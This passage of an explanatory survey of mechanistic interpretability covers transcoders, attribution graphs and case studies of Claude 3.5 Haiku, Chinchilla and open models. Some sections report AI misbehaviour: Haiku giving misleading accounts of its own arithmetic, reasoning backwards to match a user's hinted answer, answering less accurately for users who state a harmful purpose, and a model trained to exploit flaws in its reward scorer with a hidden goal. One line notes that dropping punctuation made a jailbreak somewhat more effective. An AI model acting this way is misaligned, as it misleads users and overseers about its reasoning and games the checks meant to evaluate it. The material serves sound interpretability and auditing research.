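The researchers next built a replacement model, in which attention works as usual but the transcoder's imitation replaces the output of every MLP layer. Each imitation is slightly wrong, and the errors build up because later layers work from the wrong input. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original's top prediction was wrong or had a confidence of at least 80 per cent, so the two models probably match more often on ordinary text.

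The copy disagrees with the original too often to be a good basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add it back as a fixed term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each head draws from each token, and the normalisation divisors, which rescale the residual stream before it enters a layer.

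The local model gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error terms make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that these terms are specific to the input, so the match does not extend to other prompts.

### Calculating and pruning a graph

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another proportional to the first feature's activity. The group could then calculate edges in essentially the same way as Dunefsky and colleagues. The nodes of a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

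A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activity. The weight w(s→t) adds up all the routes by which what s writes can reach t without passing through another feature, including routes through frozen attention heads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its activity before the threshold.

Suppose a tiny model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Its graph has a France feature at the token "France", a present-tense-verb feature at "is", a say-Paris feature at "is", and one error node. The France feature has an activity of 5. It writes (0.6, 0.1) at layer 1 and (0.4, 0.1) at layer 2, or (1.0, 0.2) in total. At layer 3, a head at "is" reads from "France" with an attention weight of 0.5 and copies the vector otherwise unchanged, which delivers (0.5, 0.1). The say-Paris feature reads there with encoder weights (1, 1). Ignoring normalisation, w is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the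 edge is 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. Let the other edges be:

| Source | Edge to say-Paris | Edge to the output "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Present-tense verb | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Error node | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Say-Paris | – | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 5.0 |

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges, turn each node's inputs into shares of its total, and add up each node's influence on the output over every path:

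- France: 0.20 directly, plus 0.75 × 0.60 through say-Paris, or 0.65
- Say-Paris: 0.60
- Error node: 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 0.22
- Present-tense verb: 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.13

These add up to 1.60. By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for at most 80 per cent of the total. France and say-Paris account for 78 per cent, and adding the error node would bring that to 92 per cent, so pruning removes both the error node and the verb feature. A further step removes weak edges, but here it keeps all three remaining edges.

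The pruned graph shows that France activated say-Paris, which produced "Paris", but no longer shows that 22 per cent of the influence on the answer came from an error node, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen's group tracks this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt's tokens through features. In the example, it is 0.78 if the France and verb features get all their input from tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. In the example, it is about 0.91. After pruning, the removed nodes also count as errors, so the replacement score falls to 0.65.

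Before pruning, one published graph of the 18-layer model scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. The replacement score means that errors accounted for about 39 per cent of the influence on the model's output. A graph of the same prompt made with ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 on completeness and 0.37 on replacement. In another graph, default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while keeping completeness at 0.87 required 236 nodes.

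Researchers are still improving the transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) divides a fixed budget of active features among the layers according to need. On 100 prompts, it scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness, a modest gain over the 0.577 and 0.894 of a per-layer design with the same budget. These scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the dictionaries differ.

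### Grouping features by hand

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make it readable, researchers label the features and combine those with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers combined them into one supernode.

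This work is slow and partly subjective. Automated clustering could not produce all the groupings the researchers needed, and they found human labels more reliable than automatic ones. Human labels could also be wrong. After reading example texts, the researchers thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum, which is impossible for a concept such as refusal. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the labour.

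### How well interventions agree with the graphs

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test the hypothesis by intervening on features in the original.

Ameisen's group switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. The group also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement. One layer after a change, the directions of the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they were identical. The agreement got worse with every further layer, and the sizes of the responses diverged even more than their directions. The group suspected that frozen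 normalisation partly caused the mismatch in sizes.

Tests of particular mechanisms were more successful but coarser. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once, at whichever layer had the largest effect, and kept attention frozen. To change the output noticeably, they often had to force features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. For example, reversing the supernode for "say A as the second letter" hardly affected the output "DAG", but forcing it to −5 times its normal activity had a clear effect.

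Some agreement between a graph and the interventions that test it is also automatic. If a graph shows that A excites B, and B excites C, then suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the experiment uses the same weights that were used to calculate the edge between them. The effects on C and on the output are more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues relied most on changes in the model's answer. The interventions support many short paths within the graphs, but they do not show that a whole graph is accurate.

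### What the graphs leave out

Because attention is frozen, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku answers "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the induction step, in which the model attends to that name because it followed "Aunt". Researchers had already explained induction in two-layer models, so *Circuit Tracing* concedes that the result could be seen as a regression. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it copied the letter B but not how it determined that B was correct.

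Graphs also omit inactive features, even when a feature's inactivity explains the output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name switches them off, so a graph of a correct answer does not show them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented Michael Batkin. This method requires some idea of what to compare. Without one, researchers would have to consider tens of millions of inactive features.

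Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the relevant computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the group could not trace the source of the refusal.

A graph covers only one prompt. Connections that depend only on a transcoder's weights should in principle hold across many prompts, but a lot of them are artifacts of superposition. In the 18-layer model, even among the strongest positive connections, those in the top one in a million, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Giving more weight to features that are active together makes the connections easier to interpret, but it misses cases where one feature keeps another inactive.

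Feature splitting can also hide a shared mechanism. The group wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the dictionary grew, so the larger dictionaries needed to reduce error can make this problem worse. The group had more success in a narrow domain. When it considered only features active on two-digit sums, most of the connections made sense.

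### A partial repair for attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head gives each earlier token a score that depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one doing the reading and the one it might read from. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors:

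score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · M vⱼ) + other terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activity and direction of a feature at the reading position, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the other position, and M is a matrix of the head's fixed weights. If the activities are 2 and 3 and the bracketed term is 0.5, that pair of features adds 3 to the score.

The group also had to identify which attention heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The group avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But effects through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so researchers may learn little from an edge about other prompts.

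On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the input that determines where those heads attend. Haiku then stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a feature that marks correct answers, but error nodes still hid much of how Haiku had determined the correct answer. The method also explains attention scores better than it explains attention itself, since tokens compete for attention and a head may attend to one token because something lowered the scores of the others.

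Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the extension to study why Haiku gives wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose. On 129 two-option questions, its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 48.1 per cent when the user stated such a purpose. The attention heads that normally pick out the correct answer no longer did so reliably, and the researchers traced much of this to one feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative. Suppressing that feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent, so explaining attention had led to a successful intervention on a production model. Reconstruction errors also interacted with the feature in ways the researchers had not worked out.

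An attention head compares tokens in a query-key space. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides that space into interpretable parts and measures how much of the attention score they leave unexplained. In May 2026, Anthropic published HeadVis, a tool for visualising how attention heads behave, according to *Transformer Circuits Thread*, RSS Parrot's feed of the company's research posts.

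### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder learns to match a layer's output, but it may compute that output differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The layer needs two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same solution. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training examples the same list, three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this list and produced the whole answer at once. The original layer had no such mechanism, but the sparsity penalty favoured using one active feature instead of three.

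Researchers can detect the difference by changing an input slightly. Changing the second number affects only the second output in the original layer, but in the transcoder it also affects the first and third outputs when the memorised list is present. The Jacobian is the full table of such effects. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorised feature disappeared. He cautioned that a perfect match may be undesirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

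In July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues applied the Jacobian test to the 18-layer model in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they appeared to be less faithful. The group's alternative replaces an MLP layer with a set of small linear operations, only a few of which are active at a time. It matched the Jacobian substantially better, but some of its operations were hard to interpret. The group had not yet run the test on Haiku.

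Cross-layer transcoders can also miss a step the model really takes, because their features write directly to later layers. Ameisen's group noticed that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the graph from ordinary transcoders but not in the cross-layer graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this problem on a hand-built model with two layers. The model takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares each pair, and its second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features, because eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs. Cutting the connection between the original model's layers made that model fail, which showed that it really used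 the second step.

The penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a single vector that joins everything a feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a combined length of 4, so the penalty is lower when one feature writes to all four layers.

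A longer post on the same work reports signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to conflicting explanations of how the model recites a software licence. With ordinary transcoders, a general feature for present-tense verbs helped predict "sell", and suppressing it changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such feature and suggested that the model had purely memorised the text.

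The researchers acknowledge that they do not know the model's true mechanism, so the cross-layer account could still be correct, though the effect of suppressing the verb feature is evidence against it. They suggest separately penalising what a feature writes to each layer. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

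## What the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs showed

Lindsey and colleagues published ten case studies made with attribution graphs, nine of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose cases where the method had worked, and called them a biased sample. By their own judgement, it worked for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains a single prompt, and they thought their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even on that prompt.

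The group therefore offered the cases as existence proofs, which can show that Haiku uses a mechanism on some prompt but not how often it does so.

### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate "say Austin" features. Dallas features also connected directly to Austin features.

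When the group suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When the group suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

For a harder test, the group made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features. When it suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, changing the state should not have produced another state's capital. The swap doesn't show how much the two-step route normally contributes compared with the shortcut. It also required a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

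### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. There, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The group had expected Haiku to improvise, picking a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

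The group then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the last word only when done at the newline. The planned word also affected the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku write a phrase that led towards "habit" instead.

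In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a "rabbit" or "green" feature made Haiku end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the features can control the ending, but is weaker evidence about how Haiku normally chooses one. With "green" activated, for example, Haiku followed a line ending in "light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The group found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. Either the transcoder missed them in the rest, or Haiku does not always plan.

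### Whether other models plan their rhymes

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model or its transcoder. They have looked for the same mechanism in open models, with mixed results.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations. They did best at the last word of the first line and at the newline, and the signal at the newline emerged only as models got larger. This fits the Haiku result, but a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

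*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, sets a stricter standard. A representation counts as a plan only if it both causes the later word and shapes the text leading up to it. Haiku's "rabbit" features met both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on 985 opening lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

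The same models did better when they had to plan only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Its features for the coming noun contributed to this, since switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an".

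Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the newline test on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the newline. In one set-up, steering at the newline made the injected word the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, without changing the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word "around" and still rhymes with the prompt's "about".

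These experiments used much smaller transcoders than Anthropic's, and Jacopin found features by looking at the words they promote, which could miss a more abstract plan. A further test on Gemma 2 2B used no transcoders. Jacopin took pairs of poems identical except for the last word of the third line, and copied the newline's activity from one poem into the other at every layer. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be chance. The newline's activity differed between the two poems, so it held information about the rhyme that the model apparently did not use.

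Jacopin reads this as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not a refutation, since planning may appear only in larger models. In the small models, even random features had most of their effect just before the word being predicted, so a spike in that position is weak evidence of planning. Haiku's spike came several words earlier, which helps Anthropic's case because this tendency does not explain it.

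The open-model results show how much such an experiment can depend on the researcher's choices. The best steering strength varied 25-fold between Jacopin's set-ups. In one set-up, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the effect on the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to more than 33,000-fold. Lindsey's group did not report the strength it used in the newline test and relied on one hand-picked "green" feature.

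Planning may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a search for other tasks where planning could be found in small models. Rhyme groups had distinct features, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web, but types in computer code and cooking vocabulary did not.

### Adding 36 and 59

*Circuit Tracing* first showed that Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path combines the rough sizes "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other path uses only the final digits, and a feature for adding a 6 to a 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

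When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying, so Haiku's explanation was misleading.

Lindsey and colleagues found the best evidence for the final-digit path in texts that contain no sums. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and would end at minute 45. It was active, too, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 to a 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998, as the explanation implied.

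The group did not work out how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add. Researchers have also given competing accounts of how open models add.

### Recognising a name

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. The graphs suggest that the model declines by default. Features that are active in any conversation with a user send input to features for being unable to answer, and unfamiliar names strengthen these inability features. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the inability features and allow the model to answer.

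When the group tested this by activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku output a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the answer. The explanation implied that activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt would make Haiku decline to answer, but it did not. The other interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity, and the group concluded it had found only part of the mechanism.

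The partial account still helped to explain a real error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name even though it could not name one of his papers. When the group suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer.

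### The shorter studies

Haiku uses largely the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the group classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. When the group replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt.

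In a medical example, Haiku had to suggest one more symptom to ask a pregnant patient about. It activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name, and suggested visual disturbances. With those features suppressed, it suggested decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis.

The group also studied written reasoning that does not match the computation behind it. A user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it cannot calculate directly, and mentioned having got 4. The graph showed Haiku working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the group changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku changed its reasoning to reach the new one. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, Haiku gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

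### What simpler methods could have found

Several of these explanations led to predictions that could easily have failed, including the swap to Sacramento and the change from 1995 to 1998. Another prediction could be tested by changing only the prompt. While studying a jailbreak, the researchers saw that features for starting a new sentence seemed to help Haiku break off and refuse. When they asked Haiku to leave out punctuation, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. The failed test with unknown names is also reassuring, because it shows that the interventions do not always confirm what the researchers expect.

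Passing such a test doesn't mean a graph was needed to find the mechanism. Researchers had already found two-step recall in other models, and patching activity from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas one could well have produced "Sacramento". Others had used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names. The graphs added an account of what activates those features and how they influence the answer. Changing the user's hint is an ordinary prompting experiment, and similar experiments had already revealed unfaithful reasoning.

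The rhyme and addition cases make a better argument for the method. The group's first guess about rhyme was wrong, and they used the graph to correct it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that software can search automatically for the position of a computation, so a researcher who already suspected planning could have located it at the newline by steering at every token. The two paths for addition would have been harder to guess, and Haiku's own explanation was misleading. The group believes it found things it would not have predicted, but that judgment is subjective because it did not register its guesses beforehand.

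Tools that need less compute than these graphs have since improved at revealing intermediate steps. Anthropic's J-lens uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates – October 2026* that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. A tool like this might show that Haiku represents Texas before it answers Austin, but not which features produced that representation or how later features used it.

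### Use on later Claude models

The tenth case study came closest to a safety audit. It examined the model from the 2025 auditing game, which other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The group found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations it tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the model's unwanted habits was adding a verse about the task to the end of a poem, and suppressing this and related features cut the probability of that from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. But the group already knew the hidden goal. A commenter on Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* wanted to see the method tried on hard auditing games, where the right answer is known but the investigators have to find it.

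Anthropic's most detailed follow-ups also used Haiku. Goel and colleagues studied the wrong answers Haiku gives to users who state a harmful purpose. In 93 per cent of these cases, its "correct answer" feature still responded more strongly to the right option, so the model usually had the right answer available. The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, made no such errors. Making the wrong option look more harmful to Haiku raised its accuracy from 48.1 to 81 per cent, but making the right option look less harmful did not reliably help, so the explanation remained incomplete.

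In the audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the main findings from inside the models came from steering and autoencoders. Attribution graphs may have helped elsewhere in these audits, but the main findings did not depend on them.

Research on circuits has contributed to this work in smaller ways. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Anthropic's investigators also still ask causal questions. According to Lindsey, investigating misbehaviour often requires finding out which parts of a model's context drove a decision. Attribution graphs are meant to answer that kind of question.

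### How much of Haiku the cases explain

The Haiku studies reached much further than the work on the names circuit in GPT-2 small. With a single transcoder, researchers could study poetry, arithmetic, diagnosis and refusal in a model that the public was using, and they found mechanisms they had not expected. Each explanation also took less work. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained reader could spot the key mechanisms in a successful graph within ten minutes and usually had the overall picture after one or two hours, not counting the experiments to check it. At that rate, a million graphs would still take one to two million hours of expert time.

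Coverage is much weaker. The method succeeded on one in four prompts, but the researchers chose which prompts to try, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower. A single figure also can't show whether the method is improving.

The graphs do even worse on completeness. The group's most consistent finding was how complex the mechanisms behind the model's responses are, even for simple prompts. It thought that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully, and that its own summaries nearly always left something out. It warned that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily have missed the problem. It regarded cross-layer transcoders as a step toward better methods that would replace them.

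Reading connections directly from the weights would avoid limiting the analysis to single prompts, but many of the connections in Haiku, as in the 18-layer model, seem to be accidents of superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) went back to a one-layer transformer to study this problem, because they could identify individual accidental connections there (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*).

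## Single behaviours traced through large models

An attribution graph explains one output. To explain a behaviour, researchers have to show that the same mechanism operates on many prompts, as Wang's group did in GPT-2 small for sentences with two names. A few studies have tried this in much larger models.

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. On a standard set of exam questions with four options, it chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time. Smaller models in its family could not do the task, and a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. That version did slightly better when the group scored the text of its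 answer instead of the letter, so it seemed able to identify some right answers without being able to match them to their letters. The group studied only how Chinchilla matches an answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is right.

Every part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the group could calculate how much each part directly raised the score of the correct letter. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80 per cent of the total increase, not counting parts that lowered the score. When the group copied the activity of all 45 parts from one question into another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

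The most interesting of these parts were the "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the label of the right option, such as the C in "(C)", and copy it to the output. They depend on earlier heads that carry information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. The group compressed the signals correct letter heads use to find the label into three dimensions without hurting performance.

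The group guessed that these three dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "third item", and changed the prompts to test this. Changing the punctuation between the options had little effect. When the labels were random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The signal apparently encoded partly the item's position, such as "third item", and partly its letter, such as "C". The group wrote the heads' procedure as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that it was only a first approximation and might not predict what the heads would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

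Some results were hard to explain. When the correct answer was B, patching almost any one of the 45 parts lowered that letter's score. The researchers suspected backup heads but were not sure.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) appears to give the most complete account of a behaviour in a production model. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a new line starts whenever the next word would not fit. Models learn to predict these breaks, although their input does not indicate how many characters each token contains. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and at every width Haiku predicted the breaks reliably by the third line.

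In one of the group's prompts, the line width is 50 characters. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the third so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 and leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so Haiku predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only five, and Haiku stays on the same line.

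Haiku first has to count 42 characters. Its vector for each token reflects the token's length, and attention heads in the first two layers add these lengths together. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the previous line break. After that, it also attends to recent tokens, so the attention remaining on the break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head converts this into characters at about four per token, then adjusts for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

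A head might attend only to the break for four tokens, then spread its attention over up to eight more. While it attends only to the break, its output represents a count of about 16 characters. Once it stops attending to the break, at least 12 tokens have passed, and its output represents about 48 characters. Other heads have different ranges, and adding the heads' outputs gives a more accurate count than any one head. Five heads in the first layer explained 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explained 97 per cent.

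When the group averaged Haiku's residual stream at each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The model's activity moves along this curve as the line of text gets longer. The curve is a compromise between two simpler ways to represent the count. A separate direction for every count would take up 150 dimensions, while using the length of a single vector would make either the vector for 150 enormous or neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. Ten dictionary features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at a time.

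The widths of earlier lines form a similar curve, which Haiku stores at the line-break tokens. Attention heads that the group called boundary heads compare the count with the width. The attention score between two positions is high when their vectors point the same way, and a boundary head's weights rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

In a simplified example, a dial has two degrees per character, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head that turns every count forward by 16 degrees lines them up, for a score of cos 0°, or 1. Earlier in the line, at a count of 12, the turned count is at 40 degrees, 60 degrees short of the width, and the score is only 0.5. The head therefore attends most strongly to the line break when eight characters are left. This works for any width, since a count of 72 on an 80-character line gives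 the same score as 42 on a 50-character line. The real curve's additional dimensions make the peak narrower. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between counts and widths never exceeded about 0.25 in the residual stream, but reached almost 1 after one boundary head's rotation.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku uses several heads, each with a different offset, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

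Finally, Haiku compares the space left with the length of its predicted next word. Near the end of the network, the two quantities vary along roughly perpendicular directions, so they behave like the coordinates of a point on a graph. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" is at (8, 10) and "tin" is at (8, 5). Every word that is too long lies on the same side of a straight line, so a later feature can detect these words with one weighted sum. The group placed such a boundary using average activations and tested it on real data. It scored 0.91, where 1 would mean ranking every point that needed a break above every point that didn't. Some errors occurred because Haiku had predicted the wrong next word.

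### Testing the explanation

To test the count, the group replaced the average for 42 characters in Haiku's activity at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with the average for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Similar replacements worked for the number of characters left. Deleting the six dimensions made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens.

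The group also used the explanation to design a kind of optical illusion for Haiku. It had noticed that some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of changes to source code, where a line count might have to start from somewhere other than the line break. If so, "@@" might also disrupt the count in ordinary prose. The group inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, and it disrupted Haiku's prediction. It also tested 180 two-character strings, most of which left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more. Someone who knew only that Haiku was good at breaking lines would have had little reason to expect this, so it is strong evidence for the explanation.

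The group did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or what it does when the likely next words differ in length or a word takes several tokens. The group's explanation of the count leaves out the MLP layers because the attention heads had about four times as much effect. The group tested the stages separately and did not measure how much of the behaviour they would reproduce together with the rest of Haiku ablated, so there is no overall measure of how complete the explanation is.

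The study also makes a better case for dictionary features than most earlier work on Haiku, because the group tried simpler methods first. It began with only probes and patching and made little progress, because it did not know that the count and the width were separate quantities or that Haiku stored the width only at line breaks. The features revealed both facts, but they also split one smooth curve into many pieces, which made the mechanism look more complicated than it was. The group could find the curve only because it already knew which number to plot. It warned that this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and may not work for concepts that are harder to put on a scale.

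Evidence from other models is mixed. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, though always in later layers than in Haiku. These results are correlational and were not tested with interventions. The texts were also all 150 characters wide, so a model that tracked only the space left would have produced much the same curve as one that tracked the character count.

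In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for such curves in three open models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. They found simple curves when a model could read the quantity from the current token, but higher-dimensional or incoherent results when it had to gather the quantity from several positions or infer it from meaning. Haiku has to gather its character count from a whole line, so line breaking may be an unusually tidy case.

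### Wrong answers under a harmful framing

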